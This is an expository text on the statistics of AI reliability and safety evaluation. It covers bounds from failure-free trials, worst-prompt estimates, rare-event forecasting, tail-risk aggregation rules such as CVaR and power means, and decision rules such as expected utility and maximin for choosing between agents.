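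Suppose a decision-maker will accept at most a 5% chance of any failure in a million uses. The failure rate must then be below about 1 in 19.5 million, and it takes 58.4 million clean trials to support that claim. In general, this standard requires about 58 clean trials for every planned use. If the evaluator runs only as many trials as there will be uses, a clean result is still compatible with a 95% chance of at least one failure in deployment. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one such failure is about one half.

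### Assumptions behind the bound

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs ten randomly chosen items six times each, and the system always passes or always fails a given item. If all sixty trials pass, they provide only ten independent observations, so the bound for new items is 26% rather than 4.9%.

The test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Qiu and colleagues tested their system on 181 liver cancer patients, and with complete records, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. This share fell to 94.5% when the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions and to 84.6% when they removed all imaging reports. It fell to 88.3% when they kept the records complete but added more patients with the rarer of the two cancer types. A certificate based on complete records and the original mix of patients would have been misleading for a hospital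 whose records or patient mix differed.

Missing kinds of input limit the bound in the same way. If a test leaves out a type of request that makes up 0.1% of real use, the system could fail on every such request, and no number of other trials would reveal it. An attacker can raise the failure rate far above 0.1% by sending only the requests that cause failures.

The bound from a clean run also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches a share s of them, the evaluator has to divide the bound by s. With the 87.1% detection rate from the earlier example, 59 clean trials support a failure rate below 5.7% rather than 5%.

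Finally, the system must not have changed since the test. A new model version, system prompt, tool or permission can introduce new failures, so the evaluator should restart the count of clean trials. The same applies after a repair, because the earlier trials came from a different system.

### Average prompts and the worst prompt

Clean trials spread over many prompts bound the average failure rate more tightly than the rate for any single prompt. If a system answers 90 prompts three times each without a failure, the 270 clean trials support an average failure rate below 1.1% on those prompts. But each prompt has only three trials, so the upper bound on any single prompt's failure rate is 63%.

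*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared testing of this depth with much deeper testing. Four models answered each of 90 prompts three times at temperature zero. The prompts covered 18 risk categories, including fraud, weapons and privacy. A judge model gave 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for not clearly refusing a harmful request, and 0 for harmful or incoherent output. Average scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99, so not every model looked safe, but GPT-OSS 20B (0.989) and Gemma 3N E4B (0.978) looked almost equally safe.

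Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, or 9,000 per model. These answers showed a clear difference between the two models, but its size depended on the definition of failure.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal or incoherent output | 7.8% | 19.5% |

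Broadwater presents this as evidence that shallow testing hides differences between models, but the number of samples can't be the whole explanation. Gemma's 9,000 answers score about 0.88 on the original scale, well below the 0.978 from the shallow test. Using three answers per prompt adds less than 0.02 of noise to the average here, so the two tests probably also differed in some other way.

More samples help find prompts that fail only occasionally. As expected, every model had a smaller share of prompts without a failure in the test with 100 answers per prompt than in the test with three. A prompt with no failures in 100 answers has an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate.

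The word "accelerated" comes from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to make weak parts fail sooner. Broadwater used higher sampling temperatures in a similar way, but the higher temperatures didn't reliably produce more failures. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, and the other three models changed little. So a run without failures at a high temperature isn't necessarily a stricter test than one at the normal setting.

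Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate the worst prompt's pass rate directly. They update a separate prior for each prompt with its results, then draw 10,000 random sets of pass rates from the updated distributions and record the lowest rate in each set. These lowest rates form a distribution for the worst prompt's pass rate, which one run per prompt can't provide.

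They used this method on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, where a pass means that GPT-4o mini refuses. Although the model refused most of the requests almost every time, there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. Someone who found that request could get a harmful answer on almost every attempt. Another model failed four of 15 simulated household tasks in a single run. Repeated runs showed that it could solve two of those four at least 10 times out of 15, and there was a 90% probability that its pass rate on even the hardest task was at least 3%.

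Showing that a system is reliable on its worst prompt takes many more trials than showing that it is reliable on average. Suppose a system passes 100 prompts 20 times each, for 2,000 clean trials in total. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the average failure rate. But with a separate uniform prior for each prompt, the median estimate of the worst prompt's pass rate is only 79%. It rises to 95% after 100 clean trials per prompt. These estimates are low partly because the prior gives every prompt some chance of a low pass rate, and clean results on one prompt don't count as evidence about another.

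Kher and colleagues also save trials by choosing each prompt based on the results so far. Their method estimates how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold, such as 90%, and samples the prompts most likely to reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. It needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than equal sampling on the two agent benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, it saved no runs with a threshold of 95%, because the model refused nearly every request at a similar rate. The savings apply only to estimating this count. A summary based on the worst prompt would need a different rule for choosing what to test next.

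### Why testing can't reach very low failure rates

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the wait to 114 years. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to run three times as long to support this failure rate.

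They then asked whether a developer could avoid the wait by repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair but on only 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This estimate also assumes that the trend holds at failure rates far lower than anyone has measured.

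Butler and Finelli describe one exception, a system that receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Such a system is much easier to check because the number of inputs matters. If a test takes 0.1 seconds per input, the expected time to the first failure falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and to 16 days for one input a month. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because such systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to determine whether each answer is right.

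The exception is more relevant to language models, which can answer many prompts in parallel. Broadwater estimated the cost of generating and judging 11,250 short answers at about $0.95. Even at ten times that price, the 58.4 million trials needed for a million uses would cost about $50,000. Checking the results would be harder. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would produce about 5,800 false alarms, and people would have to review them all before calling the run clean. Long agent tasks are also far more expensive, and at $1 per trial the same test would cost $58 million.

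Butler and Finelli conclude that developers of life-critical software must either accept a failure rate high enough to measure or give up on proving the rate by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

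### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's most likely next token on a random input, with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Earlier researchers had run each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, so the approximate probabilities were known. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest events are uncertain.

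The methods made different kinds of errors:

- Two methods searched for inputs that trigger the event and then corrected for having searched. They often found none for the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero.
- A third method recombined parts of the model's internal states as if the parts were independent. It avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially the lowest ones.
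- Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, was closer to the true values overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

GA-AMLS divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. It starts with typical internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates variations of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. Multiplying the shares that pass each threshold gives the probability of the event. Four steps with a 1% pass rate each would give a probability of 1 in 100 million, without the need to generate 100 million inputs.

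The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily each type of error was penalised. GA-AMLS did best or tied for first when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, the method that overestimated did better. Someone who can't tolerate a catastrophic failure would usually rather overestimate the failure rate than underestimate it. The estimates of zero are the most misleading, because they report that failures never happen when the search only didn't find any.

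These methods need access to the model's internal states, and the event was the output of a single token. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens and is harder to define. The importance-sampling method described earlier, which uses a model modified to fail more often, works for complete answers but only for one fixed prompt.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour if asked repeatedly. These probabilities vary even when all of them are low, and they use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to predict how often a much worse prompt will appear in deployment.

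The tests used requests concerning 19 substances, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts. In each test, no prompt in the evaluation set exceeded a chosen threshold for the probability of the behaviour, but some prompts in the larger deployment set did. A forecast based on the pattern of the highest values (the Gumbel-tail method) predicted the share of deployment prompts above the threshold fairly well. A forecast that assumed a log-normal distribution was much worse, because moderate errors in the most extreme values led it to greatly underestimate how often those values would occur. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts over many evaluation sets made them about twice as accurate, but someone with only one set couldn't do this.

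A forecast like this can be more informative than the rule of three because it uses how close each prompt came to causing a failure, not just whether one occurred. But it assumes that the worst prompts in deployment continue the pattern seen in the test. If a failure has a separate cause, such as an unusual file format that makes an agent delete data, the other prompts may show no sign of it.

### Evidence from outside the test

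If testing can't establish a low enough failure rate, the rest of the case has to come from prior evidence, the design of the system and limits on the harm it can do.

Prior evidence can greatly strengthen the conclusion drawn from a clean run, but the conclusion then depends heavily on that evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is free of a certain fault, and considers every failure rate equally likely if the fault is present. After 59 clean trials, the probability that the fault is absent rises to 98%. If the evaluator had started at 1%, the same trials would raise it to only 38%.

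A design argument can cover untested inputs. If an agent's account has no permission to delete records, no prompt can make that account delete them, as long as the permission system works. But the argument may be wrong. In a 2025 workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini pointed out that expensive analyses in which accidents are judged extremely improbable often turn out to be mistaken.

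The chance that an analysis is wrong can matter more than the failure rate it reports. Suppose an analysis concludes that a system fails once in a billion uses, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 100,000. The overall probability of failure per use is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported rate. Ten thousand trials without a failure would hardly change this estimate, because a system with the higher rate would pass them all 90% of the time. The trials would be more useful if the higher rate were 1 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would almost certainly fail at least once.

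Another common design argument relies on redundancy. Butler and Finelli discuss three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

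Copies of the same language model can be even less independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studied pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. If each agent failed in 1% of missions, this overlap would mean about 95 joint failures in 10,000 missions, compared with one if the failures were independent. A second copy of the same model therefore gives little protection against the first one's mistakes. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

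Limiting the damage from a failure can reduce the number of trials needed to show that serious harm is rare. Suppose an agent completes 2,995 trials without deleting a customer's records by mistake. The evaluator then deletes records on purpose in 299 further trials, and the backup system restores them every time. These results support an accidental deletion rate below 0.1% and a backup failure rate below 1%, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Multiplying the bounds gives a rate of permanent loss below 1 in 100,000 uses. Supporting that rate by testing the agent alone, at 90% confidence, would take about 230,000 trials without a failure. The calculation holds only if the deliberate deletions resemble the agent's real mistakes and the agent cannot also delete the backups.

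## Rules between the mean and the minimum

The mean lets good trials make up for bad ones, while the minimum counts only the worst. Quantiles, tail averages, power means and worst@k fall between the two, and each has a setting that controls how cautious the result is. For worst@k, that setting is a number of trials. The other three aren't defined by a number of trials, so running more trials mainly makes them more precise, whereas the minimum tends to fall as trials are added.

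### Quantiles

The 20% quantile is the score that about 80% of trials reach or exceed. The median is the 50% quantile, and the quantile approaches the minimum as the percentage approaches zero. With ten trials, we can take the second-lowest score as the 20% quantile, although some software interpolates between neighbouring scores. In the three-system example, the second-lowest score is 12 for System A, 79 for B and 94 for C.

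A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the trials below it are. C's 20% quantile would still be 94 if its worst trial had scored 0 instead of 71. A quantile can also jump when the percentage changes slightly. A's 20% quantile is 12 but its 25% quantile, the third-lowest score, is 90.

Quantiles work well for limits that a trial either meets or misses, such as a promise to answer within ten seconds 95% of the time. They work less well when a bad miss is much worse than a narrow one.

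### Tail averages

A tail average is the mean of the worst given fraction of outcomes. In finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and the quantile where that tail begins is called value at risk (VaR). Financial analysts usually measure losses, so their worst outcomes are the highest values. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) lists 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual levels, which correspond to the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of outcomes.

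| Worst fraction averaged | A | B | C | Order, best first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (the minimum of ten trials) | 12 | 78 | 71 | B, C, A |
| 15% | 12 | 78.3 | 78.7 | C, B, A |
| 20% | 12 | 78.5 | 82.5 | C, B, A |
| 50% | 59.2 | 79.2 | 89.8 | C, B, A |
| 100% (the mean) | 76 | 80 | 93 | C, B, A |

The minimum ranks B above C, but the worst-20% average ranks C above B because C's second-lowest score is 94 and B's is 79. C moves ahead when the fraction of trials averaged exceeds about 14.7%. The worst 15% of ten trials is one and a half trials, so the lowest score counts fully and the next one counts half.

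Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use an equivalent formula that starts from the quantile:

tail average = q − (average shortfall below q)/α

where α is the fraction and q is the α-quantile. For C at 20%, q is 94. One trial in ten falls short of it, by 23 points, so the average shortfall is 2.3 and the tail average is 94 − 2.3/0.2 = 82.5. If C's worst trial had scored 0, the tail average would fall to 47, while the quantile would stay at 94.

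A tail average still lets other trials in the tail offset a catastrophe. Suppose system A always scores 95, while system B scores 97 in 999 trials and 0 in one more, where it deletes a customer's database. System B's average over its worst 10% of trials is 96.0, so it ranks higher. System A ranks higher only if the tail is less than about 4.9% of trials.

### Adding up the risks of two systems

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. One of them, subadditivity, is the diversification condition, which requires that the combined risk of two portfolios never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Tail averages always satisfy this condition, but quantiles can violate it.

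Suppose two agents work independently, and each has a 4% chance of an error that costs $1,000. Each agent avoids any loss 96% of the time, so its value at risk at the 95% level is $0. But the chance that at least one of them makes an error is 7.8%, so the value at risk for the pair is $1,000, even though the separate values add up to $0.

The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $800 for each agent and $1,032 for the pair, which is less than the two agents' sum of $1,600. The pair's average can never exceed that sum, because neither agent's average loss in the pair's worst 5% of cases can be higher than in its own worst 5%.

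Rockafellar and Uryasev credit Georg Pflug with proving that CVaR is coherent, meaning that it has all the required properties. Their 1999 paper assumes a continuous distribution of losses. Their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the result to distributions based on finite samples, such as a list of ten scores.

Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, found that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and concluded that subadditivity alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. Their conclusion about finance may not carry over to AI agents, whose failures are often rare and all-or-nothing, like those in the example. But subadditivity matters only when an evaluator adds up results for separately tested systems. For ranking single systems, the better argument for a tail average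 is that it reflects how bad the failures are.

### Stochastic dominance

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose one percentage can compare systems at all of them. A system has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its quantiles are at least as high at every percentage, and second-order dominance if its tail averages are at least as high at every fraction. Anyone who prefers higher scores should prefer a system with first-order dominance, and anyone who is also risk-averse should prefer one with second-order dominance.

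C first-order dominates A because each of its sorted scores is higher than A's. B only second-order dominates A, because A's best trials beat B's. Neither B nor C dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how cautious the decision-maker is.

Some evaluators subtract the standard deviation from the mean instead. This penalises unusually good results as well as unusually bad ones, so it can contradict dominance. For example, a system that scores 50 in nine trials and 100 in the tenth is never worse than one that always scores 50. But its mean is 55 and its standard deviation is 15, so it gets 40 and ranks below the other system, which gets 50.

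Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, were early to apply dominance to language models. They compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics. They converted each metric to a percentile rank among all the models' answers, then combined the eight ranks for each answer with a weighted geometric mean. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others, regardless of margin. Each model answered each instruction once, so the tail is over instructions rather than repeated trials.

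They also tested five models for toxic output, with ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts. A bad completion may come from a difficult prompt or an unlucky draw, so the tail of the results reflects variation across both prompts and trials. First-order dominance and the more cautious second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the combined set of prompts.

Often neither of two real systems dominates the other, so Nitsure and colleagues relax the condition. For second-order dominance, they multiply each tail average by its fraction and plot the result for both systems. They then square the gap between the two curves and calculate, for each system, what share of the total squared gap comes from fractions where it fails to dominate the other. With two systems, the one with the smaller share ranks first.

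This relaxed test gives very little weight to the extreme tail. C's share of violations against B is only 0.05%, so C ranks first. The test can even rank a system with rare catastrophes first. In the earlier example, one system always scores 95 and another scores 95.2 but deletes a database once in 1,000 trials. The second system's share of violations is about 43%, so it ranks first. Strict dominance would leave the two unranked.

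### Tail averages over prompts and tasks

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used a worst-5% average to compare the social harm in 11 models' answers to 901 sensitive prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, so its worst 5% is about 45 answers. Three language models, two of them among the 11, judged the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The study combined their ratings into one harm score per answer.

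Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the only pair whose order changed between the mean and the worst-5% average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean harm score (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher worst-5% average (3.78 against 3.50). According to the study's abstract, some models with similar average risk differ more than twofold in the tail, but the main results contain no such pair. Some neighbouring models were also too close to separate when the prompts were resampled. The tail average still measures how severe the worst answers are, but it hardly changed the ranking in this study.

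Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with paired ordinary models. In an appendix on aggregation, they averaged each model's worst one, three and five tasks within each of three areas, so the tail consists of tasks rather than repeated trials. The table shows the average difference in points, with negative numbers where the reasoning models did worse.

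| Area | All tasks | Worst five | Worst three | Worst one | Three critical tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | −3.8 | −6.0 | −7.1 | −9.6 | −5.7 |
| Safety | −2.9 | −6.5 | −8.2 | −11.3 | −6.1 |
| Efficiency | −4.5 | −10.1 | −12.4 | −18.7 | −9.5 |

The reasoning models did worse under every rule, and the difference grew as the tail narrowed. The worst task can differ between the two models in a pair, so the 18.7-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that any single task got that much worse. Part of the growth could also be noise, since picking the worst task tends to select an unlucky score. The last column avoids this problem because experts chose those tasks without seeing the results. Its differences are larger than the averages over all tasks, so the reasoning models seem to have lost more on important tasks.

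### Power means

A power mean uses every score but can give low ones more influence. For n positive scores, the formula is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the ordinary mean when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which garak uses, and as p approaches −∞ it approaches the minimum.

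| Power p | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (mean) | 76.0 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 61.2 | 80.0 | 92.7 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 39.4 | 80.0 | 92.3 |
| −20 | 13.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 12.0 | 78.0 | 71.0 |

A's two failures greatly lower its geometric and harmonic means, but C's score of 71 hardly lowers C's. B overtakes C only when p falls below about −19. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so raising a score from 12 to 24 has the same effect as raising one from 47 to 94.

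A single score of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, because the product of the scores becomes 0. A system that scores 0 once in 1,000 trials therefore gets the same geometric mean as one that always scores 0. For every negative p, the power mean also approaches 0 as any one score approaches 0. Garak avoids the problem because its lowest grade is 1.

Evaluators sometimes replace zeros with a small positive number before taking the geometric mean, but the result then depends on the number they choose. With nine successes in ten trials, the geometric mean is 0.63 if a failure counts as 0.01 and 0.32 if it counts as 0.00001.

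For harm scores, where higher is worse, a cautious evaluator needs a power above 1. Abhishek and colleagues use the root mean square (p = 2) to score each kind of harm. They pool the three judges' ratings with log-sum-exp, which lies between the mean and the maximum and works with zeros. If the judges rate an answer 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.37 and log-sum-exp, at the study's setting, gives 0.69. Reversing the signs gives a similar "soft minimum" for scores where higher is better.

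### Geometric scoring of air traffic instructions

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested geometric scoring on 500 air traffic control instructions. Eight models had to identify the action in each instruction and details such as the aircraft's callsign, altitude and runway. It weighted these details using severity ratings from 40 controllers.

The linear score is the weighted share of details the model gets right. The geometric score is the weighted geometric mean, with each missed detail counting as 0.00001. In one example, getting the altitude wrong gives a linear score of 0.68 and a geometric score of 0.02. Naming the wrong controller, a less serious error, gives 0.92 and 0.39.

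| Model | Linear score | Geometric score | Share of instructions with everything right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.746 | 0.487 | 0.414 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 0.360 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.667 | 0.338 | 0.258 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.639 | 0.343 | 0.278 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.561 | 0.255 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.080 |

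Geometric scoring lowered every model's score, which is unsurprising because a geometric mean is never higher than an arithmetic mean with the same weights. Only GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus swapped places in the ranking. Controllers' ratings of 200 outputs are better evidence for the geometric score, since they had a correlation of 0.68 with it and 0.59 with the linear score.

Chang and colleagues report that varying the small constant over four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged at the precision they used. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which raising the constant from 0.00001 to 0.001 would raise the score for the wrong controller from about 0.4 to almost 0.6. The ranking may well be stable even if the scores change.

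Each model attempted each instruction once. The researchers took the geometric mean over the details within each instruction, then an ordinary average over instructions. One dangerous misreading in 500 instructions therefore lowers a model's overall score by at most 0.002.

### Why tail estimates need many trials

A tail average uses only part of the data. The worst 5% of 100 trials is five trials, and with ten trials any fraction up to 10% gives the minimum. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the true worst-5% average is 10.3 points below the mean. The minimum of ten trials is on average 7.7 points below the mean, so it overestimates the tail average by 2.6 points. This bias shrinks as the number of trials grows.

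The next table shows roughly how many trials give the same precision as a mean of 100 trials, using large-sample formulas for normally distributed scores.

| Percentage | Trials for the quantile | Trials for the tail average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 157 | 136 |
| 20% | 204 | 234 |
| 10% | 292 | 371 |
| 5% | 447 | 608 |
| 1% | 1,394 | 2,105 |

Rare failures make small samples even less reliable. Suppose a system scores 95 in 99% of trials and 0 in the rest, so its true worst-5% average is 76. An evaluation of 100 trials has a 37% chance of including no failures, which gives an estimate of 95, and a 26% chance of including at least two, which gives an estimate of 57 or less.

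A tail average may also add nothing to the mean. Bourigault and colleagues prove this for cases where results below the maximum are rarer than the chosen fraction. The tail then contains all the imperfect results and some perfect ones, which gives

tail average = maximum − (maximum − mean)/α

Two systems with the same maximum therefore rank in the same order under either rule. With pass/fail outcomes, the worst-5% average ranks systems with failure rates below 5% in the same order as the mean does, and all the others tie at 0. An evaluator needs graded scores to learn more from a tail average than from the mean.

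A smaller fraction focuses on rarer failures but requires more trials, and a trial of an agent or a multi-step workflow can be expensive.

Bourigault and colleagues try to reduce this cost for workflows in which the evaluator can restart from a chosen step. Here the tail is over repeated runs, so the method applies directly to repeated trials. The evaluator uses a small pilot to estimate how strongly uncertainty at each step affects the tail average, then samples the most influential steps more often. On six-call reviews of answers to financial questions, a cautious version of the method had a mean squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than complete runs at the same cost. The pilot can miss a rare outcome, in which case the evaluator may undersample the step that causes it. The cautious version therefore assigns part of the budget according to how often the workflow visits each step. This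 helps only if the workflow reaches the dangerous step reasonably often in the pilot.

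## Choosing a rule for a given risk tolerance

Choosing an aggregation rule, or a setting such as the k in worst@k, also means deciding how much risk to accept in return for better typical results. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can help here.

Suppose an operator has to choose between two agents. System D averages 90 and causes a catastrophe in 1% of uses. System E averages 80 and causes a catastrophe in 0.1% of uses. The scores measure only useful work, so the operator has to put a separate value on the harm from a catastrophe.

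### Expected utility and the price of a catastrophe

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory is that a rational person maximises expected utility. The decision-maker gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum:

EU = Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ)

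Here xᵢ is an outcome, pᵢ is its probability and u(xᵢ) is its utility. With repeated trials, the evaluator estimates this sum by averaging the utilities. This average is guaranteed to rank systems in the same order as their mean scores only if utility is linear in score, so that a rise from 10 to 20 is worth as much as a rise from 80 to 90.

Utility is often not linear in the score. If a clinic can use any summary that scores at least 75 and has to discard the rest, only the number of summaries that reach 75 matters. In the three-system example, B reaches 75 in all ten trials, C in nine and A in eight, so B ranks first although C has the highest mean. Smoother utility curves can also express caution. For example, if utility is the logarithm of the score, ranking systems by expected utility is the same as ranking them by geometric mean. An evaluator who dislikes risk can therefore average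 utilities instead of scores.

For D and E, suppose each catastrophe subtracts L points. D's expected value per use is 90 − 0.01L and E's is 80 − 0.001L. These are equal when L = 10/0.009, or about 1,111 points, and E is better when L is larger. Over 1,000 uses, D scores 10,000 more points than E before these losses but causes about nine more catastrophes. The operator only needs to judge whether avoiding one catastrophe is worth more than 1,111 points, which is roughly the value of 12 ordinary uses of D.

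If the operator instead scored each catastrophe as 0, D's mean would be 89.1 and E's 79.9, so D would rank first.

Expected utility theory also assumes that a high enough chance of a good outcome can make up for the risk of a terrible one. Under its continuity axiom, if a person prefers a good outcome to a mediocre one and the mediocre one to a terrible one, they will find some gamble between the good and terrible outcomes as attractive as the mediocre one. Anyone who believes that no number of good results can make up for a catastrophe rejects this axiom.

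One alternative is to give a catastrophe infinitely negative utility, but then D and E tie, since both have some chance of one. Another is a lexicographic ordering, which compares the chances of a catastrophe first and uses the scores only to break ties. This ranks E first, but would do so even if D's chance of a catastrophe were higher by only one in a trillion. It would also rank an agent that does nothing above both.

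### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely each outcome is. Taking the minimum over repeated trials applies the same idea to a sample.

If the operator already knows what D and E can do, maximin can't separate them, because the worst outcome of both is a catastrophe. The Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best outcomes, is even less helpful. If both systems score close to their averages in ordinary uses, it favours D whenever the best outcome has any weight, because D's good uses score higher and the criterion doesn't account for D failing ten times as often as E.

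Short tests usually miss rare catastrophes. In ten trials, D has a 90.4% chance of causing no catastrophe and E has a 99.0% chance, so there is an 89.5% chance that neither system causes one. The observed minimum is then close to 90 for D and 80 for E. An operator who chooses by the minimum of ten trials will therefore pick D, the more dangerous system, about nine times out of ten.

### Is maximin too cautious?

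John Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin, which John Rawls had used to defend principles of justice, leads to absurd decisions. If one system always scores 41 and another scores 95 except once in a billion uses, when it scores 40, maximin favours the first because its lowest score is higher. Raising the 95 or making the 40 even rarer would not change this.

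Critics have concluded that maximin suits only people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that they misunderstand when the rule applies, which is under Knightian uncertainty, where people know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In the example above, we know that the bad outcome happens once in a billion uses, so there is no reason to ignore that information.

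Rawls also restricted the rule. As Sunstein explains, Rawls considered it most suitable when three conditions hold together:

- The decision-maker can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The decision-maker cares very little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

An untested agent with permission to delete records could meet these conditions if a simple script already does the job well enough. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could rule out an option. Gardiner applied the argument to climate change and genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar case about nuclear power. Sunstein thinks the crop and nuclear power examples now look badly out of date, which is a reason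 to be cautious about applying the argument to any particular technology.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because avoiding the worst case usually means giving something up. Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what the decision-maker loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option has outcomes between −5 and 10 and another has outcomes between −6 and 15. Maximin favours the first option. This makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is trivial and the extra 5 points in the best case are valuable.

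Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify eliminating it. If a catastrophe subtracts 10,000 points, for example, D has an expected value of −10 and E has 70, so the operator can reject D without using maximin.

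### Choosing with uncertain failure rates

Testing rarely leaves an evaluator in complete ignorance. After 59 trials without a failure, for example, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Sunstein calls this kind of situation bounded uncertainty and recommends breakeven analysis, which here means checking whether one option is better at every failure rate below 5%.

Suppose tests put D's failure rate between 0.5% and 2%, and E's between 0.02% and 0.3%. D's rate is then 0.2 to 1.98 percentage points higher than E's. If D scores 10 points higher, E is better when a catastrophe counts as a loss of more than 5,000 points, and D is better when it counts as a loss of less than about 505. Between those values, the operator needs more trials or another rule.

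One such rule is to maximise the minimum expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Γ-maximin. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected utility under every probability that fits the evidence and judges the option by the lowest result. An evaluator could apply this by using the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If each catastrophe subtracts 2,000 points, a system that scores 90 and has had no catastrophes gets −428 after 10 trials, 70 after 299 and 88 after 2,995.

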